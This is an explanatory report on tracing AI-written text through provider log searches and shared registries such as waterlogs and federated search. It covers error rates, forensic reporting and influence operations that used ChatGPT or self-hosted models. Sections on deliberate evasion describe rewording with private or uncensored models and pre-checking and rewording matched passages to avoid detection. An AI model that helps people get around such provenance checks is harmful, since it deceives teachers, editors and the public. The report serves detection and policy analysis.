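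Chatbots rarely recite long passages in ordinary use. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave everyday writing tasks to chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and searched a large collection of web text for wording from the outputs. About 2.5% of the outputs contained a copied string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. A 300-word essay has about 1,800 characters, so accidental recitation of a whole essay should be rarer still. But at the 0.01% rate, a log that gains two billion entries a year would still gain about 200,000 outputs with a copied string of 1,000 characters. This matters to teachers because explanatory writing overlapped with the web at least three times as much as creative writing.

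*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared three models' outputs with their training data, which the developers had published. When the prompt was an ordinary sentence, at most 0.03% of the outputs were complete copies at least 50 tokens long. With no prompt, the models repeated much more, mostly software licenses, code and templates. A match on a standard license or form letter is therefore almost no evidence that an AI wrote the text.

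The provider can check for recitation by searching the model's training data for the questioned text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for the open models of the Allen Institute for AI. Its index lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so a program can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. Checking a typical answer against 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 seconds on a server with 64 virtual processors and 40 TB of fast storage.

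Building the index is the expensive part. Barmina and colleagues needed 60,000 to 70,000 processor-hours and 52 TB to index a training set of about 6 trillion tokens. At an assumed five cents per processor-hour, the computation would cost $3,000 to $3,500. That is a small sum for a large provider, but it would have to pay again for each new training set. Outsiders usually cannot build an index because most companies keep their training data secret.

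A match in recent training data shows that the text is older than the model, but not that a person wrote it, since the web now contains much AI-written text. Aerni and colleagues searched 10 terabytes of web text collected up to March 2022, as a substitute for the secret training data. A match in a collection that old is better evidence of human authorship because the collection predates ChatGPT, though it lacks everything published since. Both methods search for exact wording, so they can miss a passage that the model repeated loosely.

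### Similar answers to the same question

Two people who ask the same question often get similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked each of 25 models 100 open-ended questions, repeating each question 50 times. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same question had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family once produced the same 71-character motto.

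Much of this similarity comes from the question itself. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that 20% to 32% of answer pairs scored above 0.8 even when the answers expressed different ideas. Answers to unrelated questions typically score about 0.11. Both research groups used an encoder from OpenAI, so 0.8 has no special meaning for P-SP or BM25. They also compared models only with one another, so their results do not show how often a person's answer would score as high.

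These findings cast doubt on the assumption behind m that AI-written texts missing from the log match as rarely as human-written ones. Suppose instead that 10% of essays from rival models match something in A's log. At 30% coverage, m rises to 0.34, and a match raises an even chance of AI origin to 97%, slightly more than before. But the chance that the essay itself is in A's log is only 0.27/(0.34 + 0.01), or 77%, so a matched essay may be AI-written but come from another provider.

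The length of the longest passage that the two texts share word for word helps to separate copying from coincidence. The Qwen motto shows that 70 characters can be too few. A shared passage of several hundred characters is hard to explain by both texts answering the same question, unless they quote the same source. The comparison takes a fraction of a second once the examiner has the logged text. A short match does not rule out copying, because paraphrasing breaks up long shared passages.

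For a reworded text, the examiner can put the logged prompt to the same model 50 more times and also collect some human answers. If the questioned text is no closer to the log entry than to these new answers, the two may match only because they answer the same question. The model's 50 answers would cost five cents at the 2023 price that Krishna and colleagues assumed, a tenth of a cent per answer, but the human answers would cost far more. The provider may also have withdrawn the model by the time the examiner needs it.

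### Reporting a result

An examiner rarely knows p, and estimating it should be left to whoever decides the case. The examiner can instead report a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two competing explanations. For a match, the ratio is m/f, or about 28 at 30% coverage. The decision-maker multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, so prior odds of 1 to 19 (a 5% chance) become about 1.5 to 1 (the 59% in the table). The ratio can never exceed 1/f, so a 1% false positive rate limits it to 100, however complete the log is.

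Forensic scientists already use likelihood ratios to report other evidence. *Communicating uncertainty*, from LRCFS at the University of Dundee, describes a consensus between the UK's Forensic Science Regulator and the European network of forensic institutes on using a likelihood ratio, a range of ratios or an equivalent phrase. Phrases alone are risky because there are many different scales for turning ratios into words, as SWGDAM, an American working group on DNA analysis, found. For a log search, a range is often the most honest choice. If coverage is between 20% and 38%, the ratio for a match is between 19 and 35.

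The examiner also has to state which question the ratio addresses. The International Society for Forensic Genetics (ISFG) warns that a ratio about whose DNA is in a sample cannot be carried over to what that person did, and that doing so could cause miscarriages of justice. Similarly, strong evidence that a text is in a log is not equally strong evidence that the model composed it, or that the accused student requested it. The ISFG also advises choosing the competing explanations before seeing the results, if possible.

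American federal judges consider whether an expert's method has a known error rate and whether other researchers have scrutinized it (Mikros, 2025, *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*). An expert witness relying on a log search would need error rates that the provider had measured on its own log and on similar texts, because the published rates come from much smaller logs.

The wordings below use the illustrative error rates from this section. The dates and the passage length are invented.

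| Result | Wording an examiner could defend |
|---|---|
| No match, coverage unknown | "We found no match in A's log. We do not know what share of AI-written texts the log contains, so we draw no conclusion about who wrote this one." |
| No match, 30% coverage | "We found no match in A's log. We would expect the same result for about 72% of AI-written texts and 99% of human-written ones, so this is very weak evidence of human authorship." |
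| No match, 95% coverage | "We found no match. This result is about seven times as likely if a person wrote the text as if a model did." |
| Match, no further checks | "The text closely resembles an entry in A's log. This is about 28 times as likely for an AI-written text as for a human-written text that nobody had entered into A's service. We have not checked whether the model composed, edited or repeated it." |
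| Match, and the prompt contains the text | "Someone gave A's model this text or a close version of it. The match does not show that the model composed it." |
| Match, but the entry is later than the text | "The author's draft dates from May 3 and the log entry from May 5, so the entry cannot be the source of the draft." |
| Match, and the text is in the training data | "The text appears in the data that A used to train the model, so the model may have repeated it. The match does not show that the model composed it." |
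| Match, but other answers are equally similar | "The text is no closer to the log entry than to other answers to the same question. We cannot say that it came from this entry." |
| Match, and all the checks support it | "A's model produced a 900-character passage of this text two days before the earliest known draft. The prompt did not contain the passage, and we did not find it in the training data. This is strong evidence that the passage came from A's model, but it does not show who requested it." |

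## Deliberate use of models that keep no shared record

Many gaps in a provider's log are accidental, but someone who expects a search can also deliberately keep a text out of the logs by doing some or all of the work with an open-weight model on their own machine (a "private model"). What a search can still find depends on which part of the work went through a company that keeps logs.

It also depends on how many logs the search covers. A shared registry is any arrangement for searching several providers' logs with one query. The table compares a single provider's log with a hypothetical complete registry, in which every company that serves a model keeps its outputs and makes them searchable.

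| How the text came about | Entry in a log | What one provider's log search finds | What a complete registry finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private model wrote all of it | None | Nothing, apart from accidental matches | Nothing, apart from accidental matches |
| A logged service wrote it and a private model reworded it | The original answer | The original, if this provider's model wrote it and the rewording left enough in common | The original, whichever provider's model wrote it, if the rewording left enough in common |
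| A private model wrote a draft and a logged service polished it | The draft (in the prompt) and the polished text | A close match, if this provider's model did the polishing | A close match, but no record of what wrote the draft |
| A logged service supplied only an idea or outline | The outline | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |

### What each route leaves behind

If a private model wrote the whole boat essay, no company has a record of it, so searching a complete registry would help the teacher no more than searching a single log. The teacher would find no match in either and still couldn't tell whether the student wrote the essay or used a private model.

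A registry helps most when a logged service wrote the essay and a private model only reworded it. The original answer stays in the log, and the teacher doesn't have to guess which service the student used. The search can still miss the original, depending on the rewording. In most of the 2023 tests, BM25 still found the great majority of originals after one heavy rewording. Sadasivan and colleagues found that rewording a text repeatedly lowers recall further.

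Repeated rewording did moderate damage to a text's meaning, less than Krishna and colleagues had expected. Raters gave high marks for keeping the content to 77% of the passages that Sadasivan and colleagues had repeatedly reworded. A deceiver can tolerate more damage in a social media post than in a news article.

Later research has concentrated on detectors that judge a text by its own features. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tested such detectors on GPT-5 texts that various models had reworded. When GPT-5 reworded the texts itself, every detector's AUROC fell by more than 10 points. *ARB* cites work by Masrour and colleagues in which many detectors performed poorly on the output of paraphrasing programs and "humanizers", which rewrite AI text to make it seem human. These results don't carry over to log search. A better rewording model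 probably changes more of the words while keeping more of the meaning, which would hurt BM25 and help an encoder like P-SP. It seems to be an open question which effect is larger.

A student who uses a second company's chatbot to reword an essay makes it easier to find, because that company's log holds the reworded version word for word. A search of the first provider's log might miss that version, but a search of a shared registry would find it. For a similar reason, Krishna and colleagues, who were considering watermarks, expected a sophisticated adversary to avoid commercial services when rewording text.

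If a student drafts an essay with a private model and then has a logged service polish it, the search finds a close match that wrongly suggests the provider's model composed the essay. A student who wrote their own essay and asked for a grammar check would leave the same kind of entry. Even a complete registry could not separate the two students, because no log records where either draft came from.

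An outline shares too few words with the finished essay for a search to connect them. Suppose the outline has 60 words and the essay has 300. Even if every word of the outline appears in the essay, the word-overlap score is 2 × 60/360, or 0.33. A reworded answer of about the same length as the essay might score 0.62. A provider could lower the match threshold to 0.33, but many honest essays on the same question would then match too. More logs would not help, since they would add more outlines on the same subject. The conversation itself would show how much help the student received, but an examiner would have to find it through the student's account. (Many colleges might not object to an outline anyway.)

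The same thing happens when the finished product isn't text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI's log would contain the prompts but not the videos.

### Coverage of the people with something to hide

Coverage is usually averaged over everyone who uses AI for a certain kind of text. But a teacher would search the logs mainly for essays by students who deny using a chatbot, and those students have the most reason to stay out of the logs. Coverage can therefore be high on average but close to zero for determined deceivers.

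Suppose determined deceivers account for 5% of the AI-written essays at a college, and a registry initially holds 80% of the AI-written essays from every group of students. Some of the deceivers then move to private models. The table is based on 90% recall, a 1% false positive rate, and an even starting chance that a questioned essay is a deceiver's AI text rather than an honest student's own work.

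| Deceivers who move | Overall coverage | Coverage of deceivers | Chance of AI origin after a match | Chance of AI origin after no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 98.6% | 21.9% |
| 50% | 78% | 40% | 97.3% | 39.0% |
| 90% | 76.4% | 8% | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| All | 76% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Overall coverage falls by four percentage points even if every deceiver leaves, so the people running the registry could easily overlook the change. A match remains strong evidence until nearly all the deceivers have left, but a non-match loses most of its value once half of them have left.

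Announcing a registry could itself cause students to switch to models that keep no shared record. A coverage figure from the month before the announcement would then be too high for the students the college most wants to catch.

Staff can't use their own test texts to measure what share of deceivers' AI-written texts a log search would find, because they don't know which models and services deceivers choose. They could instead search for texts that other evidence has shown to be AI-written, such as articles published with a chatbot's remarks still in them. If only three of 100 such articles produced matches, the search would be finding very few of that group's texts. But the sample would include only careless writers, and careful ones may well choose different models and services.

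### Influence operations outside the logs

Covert influence operations are a useful test of the selection argument because their operators have an obvious reason to hide, and some are funded by governments.

According to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the Russian network CopyCop set up more than 300 websites between January and September 2025. Most of them posed as news outlets, and the operators used a language model to rewrite real news articles for them. Recorded Future, an American threat intelligence company, judged it very likely that the operators run uncensored versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models on their own servers instead of relying on commercial services. (An uncensored model is one that somebody has altered so that it refuses fewer requests.)

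Indirect evidence suggests that the CopyCop network uses self-hosted models. In March 2025, a website tied to John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely runs the network, displayed a login page for software for chatting with such models. One CopyCop article contained leftover model output giving a knowledge cutoff of January 2023, close to that of a Llama model. Dougan mentioned an uncensored Llama model at a Moscow round table and told French media that the network did not rely on commercial services.

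None of this evidence shows when CopyCop might have moved from a logged service to a private model. Recorded Future presents its findings as further support for an October 2024 *Washington Post* report, so the self-hosting probably began before 2025. The evidence supports citing CopyCop as an operation that works outside providers' logs, but not the claim that it stopped using logged services in 2025.

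If the assessment is right, a search of every provider's log would find none of the articles generated on these servers. But the articles are rewritten news stories, so the same search technique might find the originals in an archive of published news.

At the round table, Dougan complained that Western models were biased and called for models trained from a Russian perspective, so he does not seem to have chosen private models to escape a log search. A registry can therefore fail to cover an operation even if the operators don't know that registries exist.

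A refusal apparently also led a Chinese operation to use other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked in October 2025 for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found posts online with a hashtag from the report, but they did not appear to come from its models. In other reports, the user mentioned experiments with two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI could not confirm that these took place.

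A search for those posts in OpenAI's log would have found nothing, even though the log contained both the plan and a report on the results. OpenAI's investigators instead read the prompts from a suspicious account and then looked for matching activity online. The hashtag let them connect the account to that activity, which a comparison of whole texts would probably have failed to do.

### Operators who still use ChatGPT

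Some operators publish ChatGPT's output unchanged. In the same report, OpenAI describes a user with links to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, who generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Six of them appeared on six different X accounts. If a researcher had submitted those six for a log search, the provider could have confirmed that one user requested them all. Tweets are too short for a search to find reliably once they have been reworded, but these were posted exactly as ChatGPT wrote them.

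OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, shows that operators were still using the service a year after the CopyCop report. One Iranian group published nearly 100 articles under the names of seven fictitious journalists, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The group used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write pitches to editors. A log search would probably have matched many of the published articles, but it would not have shown who or what wrote the drafts if they came from outside ChatGPT.

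The other group was Russian and mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for its superiors. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that only a minority of the work was fake material. The group also ran a fake research center in Latin America, but Antoniuk reports that much of what the center published was original research by local employees who apparently did not know whom they worked for. A log search would correctly have found no match for that research, but an editor who took this as a sign that the center was genuine would have been wrong, because people can also write for a front organization.

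The internal reports in the log were not reliable either, since a log records what a user typed, which may be false. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the operators asked ChatGPT to help find incidents they could take credit for even if they had played no part in them.

In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) also described two clusters of accounts that probably came from China. In August, OpenAI reported another Russian operation, which its investigators had found through AI-generated social media posts.

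The cases disprove the strongest version of the selection argument, in which every determined deceiver avoids the logs. They can't be used to estimate what share of operators stay, because OpenAI can only catch people who use its service. Recorded Future found CopyCop from the outside, partly through mistakes the model left in the articles. A more careful operation with a private model might escape detection by both companies.

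### Why they stay

Convenience is the best-supported explanation. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that the Russians were "trying to use AI to create a shortcut and do less work", and that this helped get them caught. Both groups went to the trouble of reaching ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location, but using a VPN takes much less effort than running a model on a server.

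Sadasivan and colleagues point out that an adversary may still choose a model with detectable output if it gives better answers, then reword the result. CopyCop illustrates the risk of using a weaker model instead. Some of its articles went online with the model's comments about the rewriting task still attached, including a request for clearer instructions. Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's restrictions can make it worse at following instructions. Leaving such comments in an article would make it harder for an Iranian operator to convince a foreign editor.

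Cost is probably a weaker reason for choosing these models. The Llama models that Recorded Future thinks were most likely used have about 8 billion parameters and would fit on an ordinary laptop. But running them for hundreds of websites takes servers and someone to maintain the equipment, which Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for. A small group without a sponsor may pay less for a chatbot subscription than for the maintenance work.

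It is harder to judge whether people stay with a logged service because they don't know the provider can read their chats. The Russians gave ChatGPT their own reports describing a covert operation, as if they did not expect anyone at OpenAI to read them. But they may have known and not cared, since a banned user can open another account. OpenAI had already described one probable Russian operation as a repeat offender in 2025. A student who could fail a course has more to lose if a log search finds a match, and so has a stronger reason to switch to a model that keeps no shared record.

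No provider offers a public log search, so none of these operators had to worry about one. Their behavior shows that many people tolerate the risk of a ban, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would do if any journalist could check their articles against a shared registry.

### Whether better open-weight models remove these reasons

As open-weight models improve, quality becomes a weaker reason to use a commercial model, first for short and undemanding texts. A deceiver only needs a private model that is good enough for the job. Small models are already good enough for a school essay, but the better commercial model may still be worth the risk for a long article that has to get past an editor.

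The relevant gap in capability is between commercial services and models that people can run themselves. Most people use the largest open-weight models through a host, which may keep a log. When these models improve, some users move from one company's log to another's, and a registry that included the hosts could still cover them. It could not cover users who switch to laptop-sized models as those improve, because no company logs what they generate on their own machines.

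That would also change which routes deceivers take. People who use a logged service and then reword its output with a private model do so mainly because the service writes better. Once the private model is good enough, they can skip the service and so avoid the route on which the registry helps most.

Convenience seems to explain better than quality why most influence operators haven't switched to open-weight models, though. CopyCop was already using a small open-weight model to fill its sites in 2025, despite the model's mistakes, and open-weight models have gained many users since then. Russian and Iranian groups nevertheless kept using ChatGPT until OpenAI banned them in the fall of 2026. However, commercial models also improved in that time, and the operators may have valued the difference.

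Convenience should last longer, because a better model is not necessarily easier to install, but it would matter less if private models came ready to use in ordinary software. Ignorance doesn't depend on the quality of models. But a college that wants a registry to deter cheating has to tell students about it, and some will then look for a model it doesn't cover.

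## Ways to search the outputs of many providers at once

A teacher who doesn't know which chatbot a student used would need a shared registry, which searches several providers' logs with one query. As of December 2026, no working shared registry seems to exist for AI-written text. Researchers and policy groups have proposed several, and one team has built a prototype.

The designs differ mainly in what they store and who sees the query. The table follows the reworded boat essay through each of them.

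| Design | What it stores | Who sees the teacher's query | Finds the reworded essay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central pool of full texts | A copy of every member's outputs | The pool's operator | Usually |
| Central pool of exact hashes | A short code for each output | The operator, but only as a code | No |
| Central pool of meaning vectors | A list of numbers for each output | The operator, as numbers that reveal much of the content | Usually |
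| Federated search | Nothing new, since each provider keeps its own log | Every provider that receives the query | Usually |
| Public logs | A web page for each conversation | The search engine company | No |

Every design misses texts when a provider stays out. In the imaginary college, a registry covering provider A and all the rival chat apps would hold 620 of the 1,000 AI-written essays. If one rival that had logged half of the rival apps' essays refused to join, the registry would hold only 500. The teacher needs a list of the logs searched to judge how much a "no match" result means.

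### A central pool of full texts

In the simplest design, every participating provider copies its log to one operator. The teacher sends the essay to the operator, who searches the combined logs as a single provider would search its own. The providers never see the essay, but the operator holds everybody's conversations. A provider that joins late has to upload its old outputs before the operator can search them.

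Krishna and colleagues tested a small version of this design by searching for reworded answers first in a log of 3,000 answers from one model, then in a pool of 9,000 from all three models. The pool was a hard test for its size because it held three answers to every question. The table shows the percentage of the most heavily reworded answers that each method found at a 1% false positive rate.

| Model that wrote the answer | BM25, own log | BM25, pool | P-SP, own log | P-SP, pool |
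|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 97.8 | 95.2 | 87.7 | 75.4 |
| OPT-13B | 97.3 | 94.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 85.1 | 84.6 |

For GPT-2 XL, the share of paraphrases that the search missed roughly doubled, from 2.2% to 4.8% with BM25 and from 12.3% to 24.6% with P-SP. The extra answers had raised the threshold, as a larger log usually does.

GPT-3.5 lost almost nothing, possibly because its answers most closely resembled the human ones and had already raised the threshold for its own log. If so, the members whose models write most like people would largely determine the threshold for the whole pool, making the other members' texts harder to find.

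The test counted any score above the threshold as a detection, even if the closest entry came from the wrong model. The figures therefore measure how well a pool detects AI-written text, not how reliably it identifies the provider. A pool of ten companies' logs would also contain far more than three answers to a popular homework question, so the losses could well be larger.

### Hashes and meaning vectors

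Members can upload a code computed from each output instead of the readable text. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into 256 bits, and the same text always gives the same bits. The teacher's computer hashes the essay, and the operator looks for an identical value without seeing the essay. The lookup is very fast, and two different texts practically never share a hash.

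Cryptographers design these functions so that even a small change to the text scrambles the hash. If the student changes "white" to "pale" once, about half of the 256 bits flip. The operator can't tell from the new hash that the texts differ by only one word, so it reports no match. An extra space would have the same effect unless the software standardized spacing before hashing.

Hashing short overlapping passages helps find text that has been lightly edited. A 300-word essay contains 293 runs of eight consecutive words, and changing one word affects at most eight of them, so at least 285 would still match. But if a paraphraser leaves each word in place with probability 40%, a run of eight words survives with probability 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%, and the whole essay keeps an average of 0.2 matching runs. Shorter runs survive more often, but phrases such as "because of the" are too common to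 identify a source.

Meaning vectors change little when a text is reworded, but the same property makes it possible to work backwards from a vector to the text. Someone with a stolen vector and the same encoder can guess a text, encode it, compare the two vectors, and revise the guess until the vectors nearly match. A vector also has room for a lot of detail. OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 encoder produces 1,536 numbers, which take up 6,144 bytes at four bytes each, whereas a 20-word sentence takes up about 120 bytes.

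In *A Waterlog for Detecting and Tracing Synthetic Text from Large Language Models*, Brimhall, Weller and colleagues reconstructed text from this encoder's sentence vectors with high accuracy. They still designed a registry that uses compressed versions of such vectors. Their registry is probably the most fully developed design for a log that several providers could share.

In a waterlog, the provider encodes an answer sentence by sentence and then compresses the result to 1,024 bits with a method called SimHash. Each bit records on which side of a randomly chosen plane the vector lies. If the angle between two vectors is θ, the chance that they agree on any one bit is

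$$1-\frac{\theta}{\pi}$$

With P-SP, two human translations of the same paragraph have an average similarity of 0.76. That corresponds to an angle of about 41°, so their hashes would match on roughly 793 of the 1,024 bits. Two random paragraphs from the same book, with a similarity of 0.09, would match on about 541, close to the 512 expected by chance. SimHash therefore gives similar texts similar hashes, unlike SHA-256.

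The provider sends the 1,024 bits to a log operator, along with a sealed record of details such as the prompt and the user's ID. The operator can add entries but cannot secretly change or delete them, because each new version of the log comes with a mathematical proof that it contains the old one. To check the boat essay, the teacher's software computes the essay's hash and asks the operator for similar entries. The teacher can then ask the provider to open the sealed record. If the provider refuses, the teacher still knows the text probably came from a model.

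The proofs address a weakness of ordinary log search, which is that the teacher has to take the provider's word for the result. A provider could falsely deny that its model wrote an embarrassing text. With a waterlog, the provider could not remove the text's entry afterwards, and an accuser who planted an entry for an innocent student's essay could not backdate it.

Brimhall and colleagues tested a prototype waterlog on text from GPT-2 and OPT-13B. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected 87.7% to 97.2% of the texts that DIPPER had paraphrased, depending on the model and task, compared with 63.7% to 71.2% for a watermark. The waterlog did considerably worse than the watermark once more than half of a text was missing, because the remaining text no longer had the same overall meaning.

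A working version would face several practical problems:

- All members would have to use the same encoder and the same random planes. The prototype uses OpenAI's encoder, so OpenAI's rivals would have to send it every answer their models wrote. An encoder that anyone can run would avoid this.
- Replacing an outdated encoder would mean encoding every old text again, which only a provider that had kept the originals could do.
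- Adding an entry takes up to a few seconds, and the provider is supposed to check that the entry is in the log before it returns the answer to the user.
- An outsider may be able to recover some of the text from the compressed hash. The researchers consider this acceptable because the user's details stay sealed, but a text such as a cover letter can identify its author by itself.

### Federated search

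In a federated search, each provider keeps its own log, and a coordinator forwards the teacher's query to all of them. A provider can make its entire log searchable on the day it joins, and takes the log with it if it leaves. It can also choose its own search method. But every provider receives the boat essay, including those with no connection to it, unless the system uses cryptography to hide the query.

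Brookings proposed a similar arrangement for watermarks in 2024. A trusted organization, modeled on the nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names (ICANN), would maintain a public registry of watermarked models so that users could query all the known detectors at once. The organization could charge for each query to discourage people from repeatedly editing a text until the detectors missed it. It could also take over the detector of a company that closed. For log search, it would have to take over the company's entire archive of outputs, which would be much harder than maintaining a watermark detector's secret key and program.

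#### Errors add up across logs

A federated search gives each human-written text many chances to match something by accident. If k providers search independently, each with a false positive rate f, the chance of at least one false match is

$$F = 1-(1-f)^k$$

Searching ten logs, each with a 1% false positive rate, wrongly flags about 9.6% of human-written texts, and searching twenty flags about 18%. To keep the combined rate at 1% over ten logs, each provider has to reduce its rate to about 0.1%.

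This can decide whether a registry is useful. Suppose a college screens 1,000 essays, 50 of them AI-written, and every search has 90% recall. The table compares provider A's log with ten logs that together cover 69.5% of the AI-written essays, the share that companies still had on record in the imaginary college example.

| Search | AI-written essays it flags | Human-written essays it flags | Chance that a flagged essay is AI-written |
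|---|---|---|---|
| A's log, 1% false positive rate | 17 | 9–10 | 65% |
| Ten logs, 1% each | 33 | 91 | 26% |
| Ten logs, 1% combined | 31 | 9–10 | 77% |

With the thresholds unchanged, the registry nearly doubles the number of AI-written essays found, but most of the students it flags are innocent. Stricter thresholds fix that problem, but they miss more paraphrases, so the 90% recall in the last row is optimistic. The registry would still find more AI-written essays than A's log alone as long as recall stayed above about 49%.

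The formula probably overstates the combined error rate, because the errors are unlikely to be independent. A human-written essay that gives the standard explanation of why boats are white may resemble answers in all ten logs. The combined rate would be 1% if the same human-written texts caused the errors in every log, and 10%, the sum of the ten separate rates, if the errors never overlapped. A limit of 0.1% per log therefore keeps the combined rate at or below 1% however much the errors overlap, but it may be stricter than necessary.

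The coordinator can set better thresholds by sending the same human-written texts to every provider and adjusting the thresholds until only 1% of the texts match any provider's log. If all the providers used P-SP with the same threshold, the results would be the same as those of a central pool, because the highest score in the pool is the highest of the ten logs' top scores. Federation therefore avoids moving the texts, but recall still falls as it did in the pooled experiment.

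A provider needs a large collection of human-written texts to set a threshold with a 0.1% false-positive rate. Only about three out of 3,000 such texts would score above the threshold, which is so few that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.3%. A reasonably precise estimate would take something like 100,000 texts.

False positives also become more likely when a detector checks for several watermarks, because each added secret key gives ordinary text another chance to fit a watermark pattern. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and recommends reporting the false positive rate for the number of keys actually in use.

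### Public logs in a search engine

Providers could also publish their logs and let ordinary search engines index them. The Federation of American Scientists included a version of this idea in *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions*, a policy memo for the US administration that would take office in 2025. The Federation wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to issue guidance on how websites could show readers where a text may have come from.

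"Fuzzy provenance" is the Federation's term for exact copies of a text elsewhere on the internet. It is fuzzy because many texts have no copy, and a copy doesn't always reveal the source. A reader would highlight a long enough passage and click "learn more about this text". An "Origin Information" section would show any conclusive evidence of AI generation, such as a watermark, and a "Matches" section would list other pages containing exactly the same words.

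For example, a reader who highlighted a claim that ginger is 10,000 times more effective than chemotherapy might find the same words on fact-checking sites and in unreliable social media posts. The Federation prefers giving this context to simply labeling text "AI-generated", citing research that people are more receptive to information they can judge for themselves. The basic version searches only public pages, so it needs no cooperation from AI companies.

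An optional extension would have search engines also index the AI companies' own records of conversations from free services, but not from paid ones. Each conversation would have its own web address and date, and would include only the model's answers, with personal information filtered out. Matching records would appear at the top of the list with a label such as "ChatGPT Record". The Federation estimated that 200 million weekly ChatGPT users would produce only billions of conversations a year, which existing search engines could handle.

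If the student had copied the boat essay unchanged from a free chatbot, the teacher could find the original in seconds without contacting the provider. One copied paragraph would be enough, because a search engine can look for a phrase within a page. But the reworded essay would produce no match. The Federation gives paraphrasing as a reason not to rely on watermarks alone, and an exact search is even easier to defeat, since a small change to the highlighted passage prevents a match. The student could also search for the essay before handing it in and reword whatever matched.

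Omitting the prompts protects users, but the teacher could no longer tell whether the chatbot had written an essay or only proofread it. Removing names and places would also prevent exact matches for any passage that contained them.

The Federation made the extension optional because of several trade-offs:

- Someone might still identify a user by reading all the answers in a conversation together. The Federation suggests removing precise locations while keeping states, showing the answers in random order, and letting users request removal.
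- Users could be asked to opt in, or allowed to opt out, but the Federation concedes that this might make the matches much less reliable.
- Competitors could train their models on the published answers, although they would not get the prompts or anything from the paid models.
- AI companies might accidentally train on the AI-written pages, but they could exclude them by web address.

Unlike the other designs, a search engine could find a model's text even if the provider declined to publish its records, as long as somebody had posted an exact copy. This would rarely help with school essays, because students don't usually publish them.

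### Storage and computing costs

The 2023 estimate of 5 TB of ChatGPT text a month is far too low for today's volumes. The gateway OpenRouter alone handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to November 22, 2026. At the five bytes per token that Krishna and colleagues assumed, storing all of it would take about 4,500 TB a month. Much of that total is prompts and hidden reasoning, so storing only the answers would take less space.

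Suppose a large chat service generates 3 billion answers a day, averaging 500 tokens each. (The daily number is not a published figure.) The service would produce 225 TB of text a month, 45 times the 2023 estimate. The table shows how much space a year of these answers would take up in each format, and what storing them would cost at an assumed $20 per terabyte per month.

| Format | Bytes per answer | Storage for one year of answers | Monthly cost |
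|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hash (SHA-256) | 32 | 35 TB | $700 |
| Compressed meaning hash (1,024 bits) | 128 | 140 TB | $2,800 |
| Full text | 2,500 | 2,700 TB | $55,000 |
| Meaning vector (1,536 numbers) | 6,144 | 6,700 TB | $135,000 |

These figures leave out prompts, backup copies and search indexes, which could make the total several times larger. A large provider could still easily afford the storage. The full vectors take up more space than the texts they represent, so an operator who stored them to protect privacy would pay more for limited protection.

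Searching is more expensive if the computer compares the essay with every entry. In the 2023 experiments, a 14-core processor took about a second to search 15 million entries. At that speed, one machine would take about 20 hours to search a year of answers. If each core costs five cents an hour, a query would cost about $14. Limiting the search to the two weeks of an assignment would reduce the cost to about 54 cents, and 100 machines could finish in under 30 seconds. Screening 1,000 essays would then cost about $540 for each log of this size, or $5,400 for ten logs.

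A provider can cut these costs further with an approximate index, which skips most of the comparisons but may miss some matches. In a federated search, each provider would pay for its own machines, whereas the members or users of a central pool would have to fund the operator.

### What companies already share

Rival technology companies already share hashes of known terrorist content through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which four companies founded in 2017. Each member can use the hashes to look for copies on its own service. At the end of 2024, GIFCT had 33 members and hashes for 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts (GIFCT, 2025). Seven more companies, including Anthropic, joined the following year, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

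GIFCT's governance is a useful model for a registry of AI outputs. Its board, which consisted of Meta, Microsoft and YouTube at the time of the 2024 report, takes advice from a committee of academics, officials and civil society groups. Members can comment on individual hashes, and GIFCT has a procedure for removing them. A registry of AI outputs would need similar rules for correcting entries and settling disputes.

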